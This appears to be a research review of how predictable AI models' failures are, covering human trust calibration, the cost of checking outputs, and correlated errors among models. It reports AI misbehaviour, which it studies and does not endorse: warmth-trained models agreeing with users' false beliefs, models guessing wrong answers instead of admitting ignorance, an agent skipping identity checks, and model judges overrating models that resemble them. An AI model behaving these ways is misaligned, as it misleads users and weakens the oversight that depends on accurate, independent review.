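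Models missed a requirement 27% of the time when it was for some object to be present, and at most 8% of the time for other kinds of requirement. For example, when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models on average recommended driving only 46% of the time. An overseer can use this pattern because she can tell before asking whether an errand involves bringing something along. Models made the opposite error, applying a requirement that isn't there, at similar rates for all kinds of requirement (19 to 28%), so the kind of question hardly helps to predict it.

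Asking the models to reason more carefully did little. The tests paired three general instructions, such as listing the conditions that must hold, with four models, and only one of the 12 pairings reliably improved selectivity, by four percentage points. The tests used versions available in July 2026, so they don't cover the latest models. They measured only how answers depend on the wording, so they don't show what happens inside the models or why the models miss the presence of objects in particular.

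### Reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers

After a model has learned from text, developers can train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the steps that led to right answers more probable. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Skills that this training doesn't cover may improve much less, or not at all.

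In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". Models receive words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, so they don't process the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement to reason at length, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. The better results of o1-preview on rare tasks also suggest that this kind of training can help. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement, because the models may also differ in other parts of their training.

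Vision seems to have gained less. Misread images caused most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and two models on the ClockBench leaderboard read clocks less well than closely related models that reason less. A lack of checkable answers can't explain poor clock reading, since a program could draw any number of clocks and mark the answers. If a computer can check a task, developers could train a model on it, but outsiders rarely know whether they did. Without a list of the training tasks, an overseer can make only a rough forecast, such as that a model will be better at writing code that passes tests than at judging whether the code is easy to maintain.

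Reinforcement training can also make a model's stated or internal confidence less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement training and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint these measurements.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' main argument is about hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

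Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. They prove that if a model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least close to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

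Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday, with p = 1/365, earns more on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

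They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% likely to be right.

The case against current scoring rests on this arithmetic and on the count of tests. It would be stronger with an experiment in which developers changed the scoring and measured whether the model guessed less. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory of rare facts, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it made a true statement that isn't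 in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it still doesn't explain failures on questions like the one about the car wash, where the model needs no rare fact.

An overseer can often guess which facts are rare. A model is more likely to be wrong about the thesis title of an obscure scientist than about Einstein's. The scoring rule explains why models so often give a definite wrong answer to questions about rare facts instead of declining, but it doesn't help the overseer locate errors, because it applies to all questions alike.

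### Side effects of a warmer style

Training meant only to change a model's tone can also change its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and the warm models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

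The warm models had error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for one small model's score on the knowledge test, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

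To check whether the warmth or the additional training was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also increased errors, but less consistently.

The researchers suggest a parallel with people, who soften hard truths to preserve a relationship. If warm replies in the original training text tend to agree with the other person, making a model warmer could also make it more agreeable. The experiment shows that the effect exists, but it doesn't test this explanation or show which facts the model will get wrong. A user's sadness or false belief is visible in the message, but a user who holds a false belief will have trouble recognizing that it is false.

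### How much the warning signs help

These causes can be compared by the share of squared forecasting error that each one's warning sign removes. Suppose half the ciphers in a set had the most probable answers and half the least probable. o1-preview's success rates were 92% on the first kind and 47% on the second, so knowing which half a cipher came from would remove about 24% of the error. In a set where half the requirements concerned the presence of an object, and the success rates for the two halves were 73% and about 98%, knowing the kind of requirement would remove about 13%.

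Knowing that a user is sad would help much less in predicting errors. If the original models were wrong on 20% of questions whatever the user's mood, the warm models would be wrong on about 27% of neutral messages and 32% of sad ones. Knowing the user's mood would remove less than 1% of the forecasting error. A developer has good reason to care about five extra errors per hundred replies to sad users, but an overseer who checked only those replies would miss nearly half the errors.

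These figures depend on tests that researchers designed to bring out each effect, and an equal mix of easy and hard cases is unlikely in practice. If only one errand in 20 required bringing an object, knowing which one would remove about 9% of the forecasting error instead of 13%. Even the strongest of these signs leaves most of the error. Bhatia could predict failures on the 15 puzzle much better because the training boards were known, but companies seldom publish as much about the data and tasks they use to train commercial models.

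## How people judge where a model can be trusted

Most users know little about how a company trained its model, so they judge the model by the answers they have seen. Someone who watches it derive a formula for compound interest will probably let it add up an invoice, because a person who could derive the formula could almost certainly do the addition.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested how accurate such inferences are about people and about models. Respondents saw an answer to one question and estimated the chance that whoever gave it would get another question right. The questions were high school chemistry problems and logic puzzles about three objects. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which, so they had to apply the same expectations to both.

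The more confident respondents were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. This relationship was less clear for models. The comparison was small, with 585 pairs of questions and only 15 people supplying the human answers.

### Overtrust, undertrust and algorithm aversion

Research on trust in machines began long before chatbots, with studies of autopilots, alarms and industrial control systems. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse, relying on a machine where it performs badly, from disuse, neglecting a machine that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, linked both to trust. People tend to misuse a machine when they trust it to do more than it can, and to leave it unused when they trust it too little.

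Lee and See also described the "resolution" of trust, which is how closely a person's trust follows differences in what the machine can do. Suppose the hospital clerk knows that his model copies 90% of drug doses correctly but hasn't noticed that all its errors are on handwritten letters. If he checks 100 of the 1,000 letters at random, he will find about 10 of the 100 errors. His trust is right on average, but he overtrusts the model on handwritten letters and undertrusts it on typed ones.

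Seeing a model make a mistake can also lead people to trust it less than they should. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let participants choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, chose it less often than participants who hadn't. This happened even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

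People are more likely to trust a model too little or too much when its abilities are uneven. A programmer who sees a model miscount the letters in a word may stop using it for code that it would write well. Another programmer who has seen it write good code may believe it when it miscounts letters.

### The human generalization function

In their main study, Vafa and colleagues measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They call this the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), which is the probability that a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

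Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer x correctly. They then saw how a model had answered x′ and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model, and each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions. The pool held 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. Of these tasks, 57 were school, university and professional subjects, and 22 were tasks that other researchers had designed to be hard for models.

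For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect how well people expect it to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and asked about those pairs more often. They collected 18,972 examples.

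People generalized similarly enough for a program to predict their judgments. On 492 pairs set aside for testing, BERT achieved an AUROC of 0.81 in predicting whether people would revise their estimates, compared with 0.60 for a simple rule based only on whether the model had got x′ right. A developer could use such predictions to find out what users will wrongly expect after seeing a particular success.

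BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). This could be reasonable, although it resembles algorithm aversion. If someone expects a right answer with probability p, her beliefs are consistent only if p times the average rise in her estimate after a right answer equals (1 − p) times the average fall after a wrong one. If p is 0.7, the fall should be more than twice as large as the rise, because a wrong answer surprises her more.

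Some of the inferences that misled people look sensible. Respondents who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, which Meta's Llama-2 got wrong. The same model correctly tracked which positions three footballers played after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question, so even a user who trusted it only on nearly identical tasks would have been wrong.

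### When mistakes are costly

A model can do at least as well as another on every question and still fail more often in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the simpler model can do only arithmetic will give it nothing else, and it will never fail. If she concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, it will fail on a third of them. It will also solve problems the simpler model never receives, so its higher error rate doesn't necessarily make it less useful.

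To compare real models, the researchers scored each pair of questions as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's belief that it will, and α sets how much wrong answers count relative to right ones. They averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average, so that each model's result lies between 0 and 1. A weight of α corresponds to a user who relies on a model only when she is at least α/(1 + α) sure of it. That is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

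GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold, 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392. The paper concludes that large models can inspire false confidence, so more capable models may do worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems. The calculation uses beliefs estimated by BERT, because nobody surveyed people about each model separately. The average came from 500 sampled pairs, so a difference of 0.013 could be due to chance.

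The score also doesn't measure how many mistakes a model makes. When α is 99, right answers hardly count, and the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong. People's estimated belief was therefore about 62% on the questions GPT-4 failed and 61% on those Alpaca failed. If GPT-4 were wrong on 30% of questions and Alpaca on 60%, users would still misplace about half as much trust in GPT-4 overall as in Alpaca.

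A more accurate model answers more of the sample questions correctly, which raises people's expectations of its other answers, including the wrong ones. This would happen even if its abilities weren't jagged. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that people trusted a stronger model no less on the questions it would fail.

### The consultants who relied on GPT-4

The field experiment behind the phrase "jagged technological frontier" measured what happens when professionals misjudge a model in their own work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them GPT-4. About half the consultants did tasks GPT-4 could do well, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, using the model for such tasks can improve a worker's performance by up to 40%.

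The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and a file of interviews with company insiders. The researchers had designed the spreadsheet to look complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how to read it. GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time compared with no AI |
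|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% less |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it | 60% | 30% less |

Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than the group without it. Yet graders who didn't know the right answer rated the GPT-4 groups' recommendations as more coherent, even among those that were wrong. A manager who judged the recommendations by their reasoning would have had little warning of the errors.

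The 19-point loss isn't an estimate of how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers looked for a task that people do well and GPT-4 does badly. The experiment also doesn't show why consultants relied on the model. They may have generalized from earlier successes with chatbots, or the answer's fluency alone may have convinced them.

The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models might well notice the details in the interviews. The results are still relevant to any task that a newer model gets wrong just as convincingly.

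### What readers take from an explanation

The consultants had to judge GPT-4 partly from the text it wrote. Mark Steyvers and his colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, measured how well people can judge from such text whether a model is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

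The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. For participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUROC was only 0.59 or 0.60. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Experts judging everyday questions in their own field might do better.

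The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence closely followed the certainty these phrases expressed. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although long explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants were better at judging the answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. However, Steyvers and his colleagues only simulated this match, by selecting the cases in which the wording happened to fit. No participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. People who used such a system might learn to take the wording more seriously, or they might stop noticing it.

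Better judgment of the model's answers didn't lead to better answers from the participants. When participants replaced the model's answer with their own on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert, which the participants could not do.

### Learning where a system fails

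People can also learn from practice, if the system's failures follow a pattern they can recognize. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn a system's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. They paid online workers to play a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours passed along an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. The worker could accept Marvin's label or press a button to compute the right answer.

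Accepting a right judgment earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. If Marvin was right with probability p, accepting earned 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to recognize them and could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

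Workers' losses shrank over the rounds as they learned. In one worker's game, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, and was then surprised by a failure on a small blue one. She needed about 45 rounds to play well consistently, and even later she briefly forgot about the red ones. Her false ideas each fitted some of what she had seen, and she corrected them only after further mistakes.

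Bansal and colleagues found that an error boundary is easier to learn when it is simple and when it is consistent, meaning that the system always fails on one side of it and never on the other. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on only one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it also failed on another, such as small circles. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

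The game probably makes learning look easier than it is with a language model. Workers found out immediately whether each decision was right, and the objects had only a few features. A chatbot user may never discover that an answer was wrong, and has to find the relevant features herself. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which may have excluded some who tried and failed to learn.

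Current models are particularly hard to judge because they can fail inconsistently on the same kind of task. If a model fails on a kind of task one time in five, a user will see four successes in a row about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and she may then stop checking. At that success rate, accepting the model's answers would earn her nothing on average under the game's payments.

### Updates that undo what users have learned

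An update can make a system more accurate and still make its users' work worse. Suppose the clerk has learned that the system misreads handwriting, so he copies the 100 handwritten letters himself and no errors reach the database. A new version is wrong on 10 handwritten letters and 30 typed ones, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 96%. If the clerk still copies only the handwritten letters himself, 30 wrong doses reach the database.

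Developers can limit this damage by training for compatibility, so that the new version keeps getting right what the old one got right. This may mean a smaller gain in accuracy. For the clerk, a new version that could read half of the handwritten letters and still made no mistakes on typed ones would be safer than the 96% version, although it would be 95% accurate.

Companies replace their language models every few months, and users may not know which tasks the new model does better or worse. Someone who has learned a model's weak spots from practice has to test them again after each update, along with the tasks that the model used to do well.

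### Training, warnings and descriptions

General training in using a model doesn't necessarily teach people where it fails. Consultants given GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it did about 10 percentage points worse on the brand task than those given only GPT-4. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it could be chance. If it was real, the overview may have made consultants more confident in the tool or quicker to finish.

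The experiments with "I am not sure" give some support for putting warnings in the answer itself, provided that the warnings match how likely the model is to be right. MIT Sloan also suggests that developers work on the interface, because wrong answers can look credible. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it may lower a user's average trust but doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

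A more specific approach is to tell users what testers have found. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers write "behavior descriptions" of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. For the clerk, one sentence about how the original model performs on handwritten letters would replace weeks of practice.

The experiments with Marvin suggest that short, simple descriptions would be easiest to use, but the participants learned by practice, not by reading. A description also can't cover weaknesses that testers haven't found, and the developer has to revise it whenever an update changes the model's errors.

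Researchers know little about which patterns of failure people can learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. The best evidence on the effects of practice still comes from simple games, so it is too early to assume that experienced chatbot users know where their models fail.

### Gans's model of users who cannot see the weak spots

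Gans, whose bridge illustrated how often users meet a model's weak spots, also worked out when such users should adopt a model at all. Tasks lie along a line, and the right answer changes randomly from one task to the next. The more distance there is between two tasks, the more their answers tend to differ. The model knows the right answers at scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length, and makes the best possible guess in between. For a task at distance a from the known point on one side and b from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

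σ² = ab/(a + b).

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap.

Using the model on a task is worth 1 − σ²/q to the user, and not using it is worth zero. q is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who can't see the known points has to decide by the average error. Because long gaps contain more tasks, the average gap around a task is 2/λ, twice the average gap between points. The average squared error within a gap is a sixth of the gap's length, so the average over tasks is 1/(3λ). She should therefore use the model only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

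If q is 0.2 and λ is 1, this user should not use the model, because using it on everything would be worth −0.67 per task. A user who could see σ² for each task would use the model whenever σ² was below 0.2, which is true of about 41% of tasks. The table shows how the value per task changes as developers add known points.

| Known points per unit (λ) | User who can't see the weak spots | User who can |
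|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (refuses the model) | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Seeing the weak spots is worth about 0.2 per task in the first two rows but only 0.03 in the last. Gans concludes more generally that better models and better information about their errors are complements while the model is too unreliable to use blindly, and increasingly become substitutes once it passes that threshold. If mistakes do more harm, q is smaller and the model has to be better to reach the threshold.

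In Gans's theory, users know the average error and are uncertain only about where the errors are, whereas participants in the other studies often overestimated a model's accuracy. The theory also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its information, but some chatbots recommend walking to a car wash despite having information about what it is for.

Gans also considers users who learn the model's weak spots from experience, and derives a limit on how fast they can learn them. Learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. The first condition agrees with the finding that workers did worse when Marvin's objects had more features. Users also get no new evidence about tasks they no longer give to the model. For example, a clerk who copies every handwritten letter himself won't notice when an update enables the model to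 read them.

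## What it is worth to know where a system fails

Learning where a system fails takes time, and an update can make the lessons useless. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much harm the knowledge prevents. The easiest way to work that out is to compare two systems with the same accuracy.

### Fifty errors in a thousand tasks

Suppose systems A and B each do 1,000 tasks and make 50 errors. A makes 40 of its errors in a group of 100 tasks that its operator can recognize beforehand, such as handwritten letters, and 10 in the other 900. B's errors are spread evenly over all its tasks. A reviewer has time to check 100 tasks and catches every error in the ones he checks. If he checks A's weak group, 10 errors remain. If he checks 100 of B's tasks, he catches only about 5 errors, and about 45 remain. He would have to check about 800 of B's tasks to leave only 10.

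A reviewer who didn't know about the group would do no better with A than with B, and one with outdated knowledge would do worse. If an update moved the 40 errors to a different 100 tasks, a reviewer who checked the old group would find only about one error.

The advantage also shrinks as the operator tolerates fewer errors. Getting down to 5 errors takes 550 checks with A and 900 with B, while getting down to one takes 910 with A and 980 with B. An operator who can't accept any errors has to check all 1,000 tasks with either system.

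Predictable errors are also easier to fix. Rabanser and colleagues point out that developers can debug failures that always occur on the same identifiable tasks, which is much harder when a system fails different tasks on every run.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a review catches the error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of the check. A check prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, so it is worth making when

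p × d × L > c.

The operator should check any output with a chance of error above c/(dL). If a check costs $2, an uncaught error costs $100 and reviewers catch every error, that threshold is 2%. A's weak group (40% errors) and all of B's tasks (5%) are above it, while A's other tasks (1.1%) are below it.

The table shows the cheapest plan for each system when a check costs $2. The totals include the cost of both the checks and the remaining errors.

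| Loss per error | Best plan for A | Best plan for B | Saving with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Check nothing: $200 | Check nothing: $200 | $0 |
| $40 | Check the weak group: $600 | Check everything or nothing: $2,000 | $1,400 |
| $100 | Check the weak group: $1,200 | Check everything: $2,000 | $800 |
| $1,000 | Check everything: $2,000 | Check everything: $2,000 | $0 |

Knowing about the weak group saves money only if it changes which tasks the operator checks. She should pay no more than that saving, per 1,000 tasks, for the testing that reveals the group.

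The saving disappears when errors are very costly because the table assumes enough reviewers to check everything. If the operator can make only 100 checks, A leaves 35 fewer errors than B, and at $1,000 per error, knowing where the system fails is worth $35,000.

### Severe errors and imperfect reviewers

Checking outside the weak group can prevent more loss if the errors there cost more. Suppose A's 40 errors in the weak group are badly formatted dates that cost $10 each, while its other 10 errors are wrong drug doses that cost $2,000 each. A check in the weak group then prevents an average loss of $4, and a check anywhere else prevents about $22. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example of two file-management agents that are both 80% accurate, where one occasionally misnames a folder and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

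Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic. This makes L hard to estimate from experience. If one error in 10,000 costs $10 million, it adds $1,000 to the average loss per error. But an operator who had recorded 1,000 errors would have a 90% chance of having seen none that bad, and in that case would set L far too low.

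Reviewers also miss errors, especially if they trust the system too much. If they catch 60% of the errors they check, 100 checks leave 26 errors with A and 47 with B, and checking everything leaves 20 with either system. Reviewers may also do worst on the same cases as the system. If the clerk struggles with bad handwriting too and catches only 20% of the errors in A's weak group, 42 errors remain after 100 checks, only slightly fewer than the 45 that a perfect reviewer would leave with B. In such cases, phoning the doctor who wrote the letter would help more than having the clerk check it.

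A reviewer can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If this happens to a share f of the right answers he checks, a check is worth

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × L − c.

With d at 60% and f at 2%, checking the 900 tasks outside A's weak group would correct about 6 errors and introduce about 18. Participants in Steyvers's experiment also made things worse when they overruled the model. An operator therefore also benefits from knowing where a system is reliable, because she can skip checking that work.

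### Whether high accuracy is enough

If a system fails rarely enough, it may not matter where it fails. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection to their work that users might tolerate an agent that is right 99% of the time, even if the other 1% is completely unpredictable. They reply that autonomous work with high stakes would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that.

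They give no derivation for these figures, but the rule for checking shows when they make sense. Leaving everything unchecked is reasonable if the average error rate is below c/(dL). With perfect review, three nines (99.9% accuracy) are enough when an error costs up to 1,000 times as much as a check, and five nines (99.999%) when it costs up to 100,000 times as much. If a check costs $5, those limits are $5,000 and $500,000, plausible costs for a misdirected payment or a serious medical mistake. For an error that costs $100, such as a wrong hotel booking, 95% accuracy would be enough, so the objection is right about much everyday work.

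Reliability figures must also apply to whole tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 100-step task without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

Whether agents will get there is uncertain. In the same post, Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. If going from 90% to 99% took two years, the same pace would reach 99.9% two years later and 99.999% four years after that. If they are right, progress will be slower than the straight line suggests, but it need not stop.

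An operator who wants to stop checking also needs evidence that the system has reached the required accuracy. Showing 99.999% accuracy with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 representative tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the far lower failure rates that life-critical software needs.

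In an appendix to their study, Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. They consider this point empty in practice, since current agents are far from perfect accuracy and researchers keep designing harder tests as abilities grow. Harder tests keep scores low, but they don't make the work an operator needs done any harder. For a fixed job, such as copying drug doses, a model could become accurate enough that nobody needs to know where its remaining errors are.

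### Exploiting and excusing known weaknesses

An attacker may also be able to use a weakness that an operator can predict. If a fraudster submits 100 forged prescriptions, all handwritten, A might accept 40 and B only 5. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that skips the identity check when a caller volunteers a booking reference. This is harmless while callers are genuine customers, but anyone who guessed a reference could exploit it.

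The attack on A fails if the operator knows about the weak group and reviews it properly, so the danger is greatest when attackers discover the weakness first. Scattered errors offer little protection if an attacker can keep trying. Someone with a 5% chance of fooling B on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. There is a case for giving reviewers more detail about a fraud detector's weaknesses than the public gets, but a hospital has little reason to hide that its software misreads handwriting.

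The benefit of predictable failures depends on somebody acting on the prediction. A company might instead use a known weakness as an excuse, warning customers about it and leaving them to deal with the consequences. Patients with handwritten letters would then face a 40% risk of a wrong dose under A, compared with 5% under B. If the hospital checked those letters and caught every error, these patients would face no risk and the others a 1.1% risk, so everyone would be safer than under B.

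Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early, or could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures. A good score may not legally excuse a company when its agent fails. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. That ruling doesn't settle whether a company would be responsible if it had clearly disclosed the weakness beforehand.

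### A second system as a check

When nobody knows where a system fails, an operator can give the same task to a second system and look for disagreement. Suppose each system has an error rate p and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both fail on the same task is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

Two systems that each fail on 5% of tasks would both fail on about 2.5 of every 1,000 tasks if their errors were independent, and on about 26 if the correlation between their errors were 0.5.

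The correlation between the systems' errors also determines how well the second system can check the first. If the errors are independent, the second system is right on 95% of the tasks the first gets wrong, but at a correlation of 0.5 it is right on only 47.5%. It may expose some of the remaining errors by giving a different wrong answer, but if both systems make the same mistake, the operator has no warning.

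Engineers used this method long before language models existed. Two separate programs controlled the flaps and slats on the Airbus A310's wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. In both cases, the system went into a safe state when the programs disagreed, so nobody had to work out which one was right.

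*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

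Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

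The second program would still have reduced the failure rate by a factor of more than 50. On average, a single program failed on about 702 of the million cases, and a pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on less than one case, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of 36.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs and that it didn't mean using several versions never works. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

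### Shared errors among language models

Language models have more in common than those students' programs, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, pairs among 71 models did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

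Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed, so using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links them.

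Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions will be both right or both wrong on 82% of them. The researchers built on a measure of agreement beyond chance,

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

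which would be 0.5 if those two models agreed on 91% of questions. Their own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

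Shared errors make models worse at reviewing each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. In the rule for checking, this lowers d for the errors the reviewing model shares.

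Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models from early 2025 or before, but later work with other models suggests the same. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, both in a mixed set of tests and in a harder one. If each model had failed independently on 15% of questions, all 15 would have failed together on fewer than one question in a trillion. The models failed together much more often than even the average correlation between pairs predicted, so the formula for two systems can't simply be extended to many.

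Some of these joint failures may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every correct model look wrong. Such mistakes could also exaggerate the similarity between accurate models, since they make up a larger share of those models' apparent errors. But they probably don't explain all the joint failures. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible mistakes in the key. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Different models still tended to err on the same questions in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of outliers.

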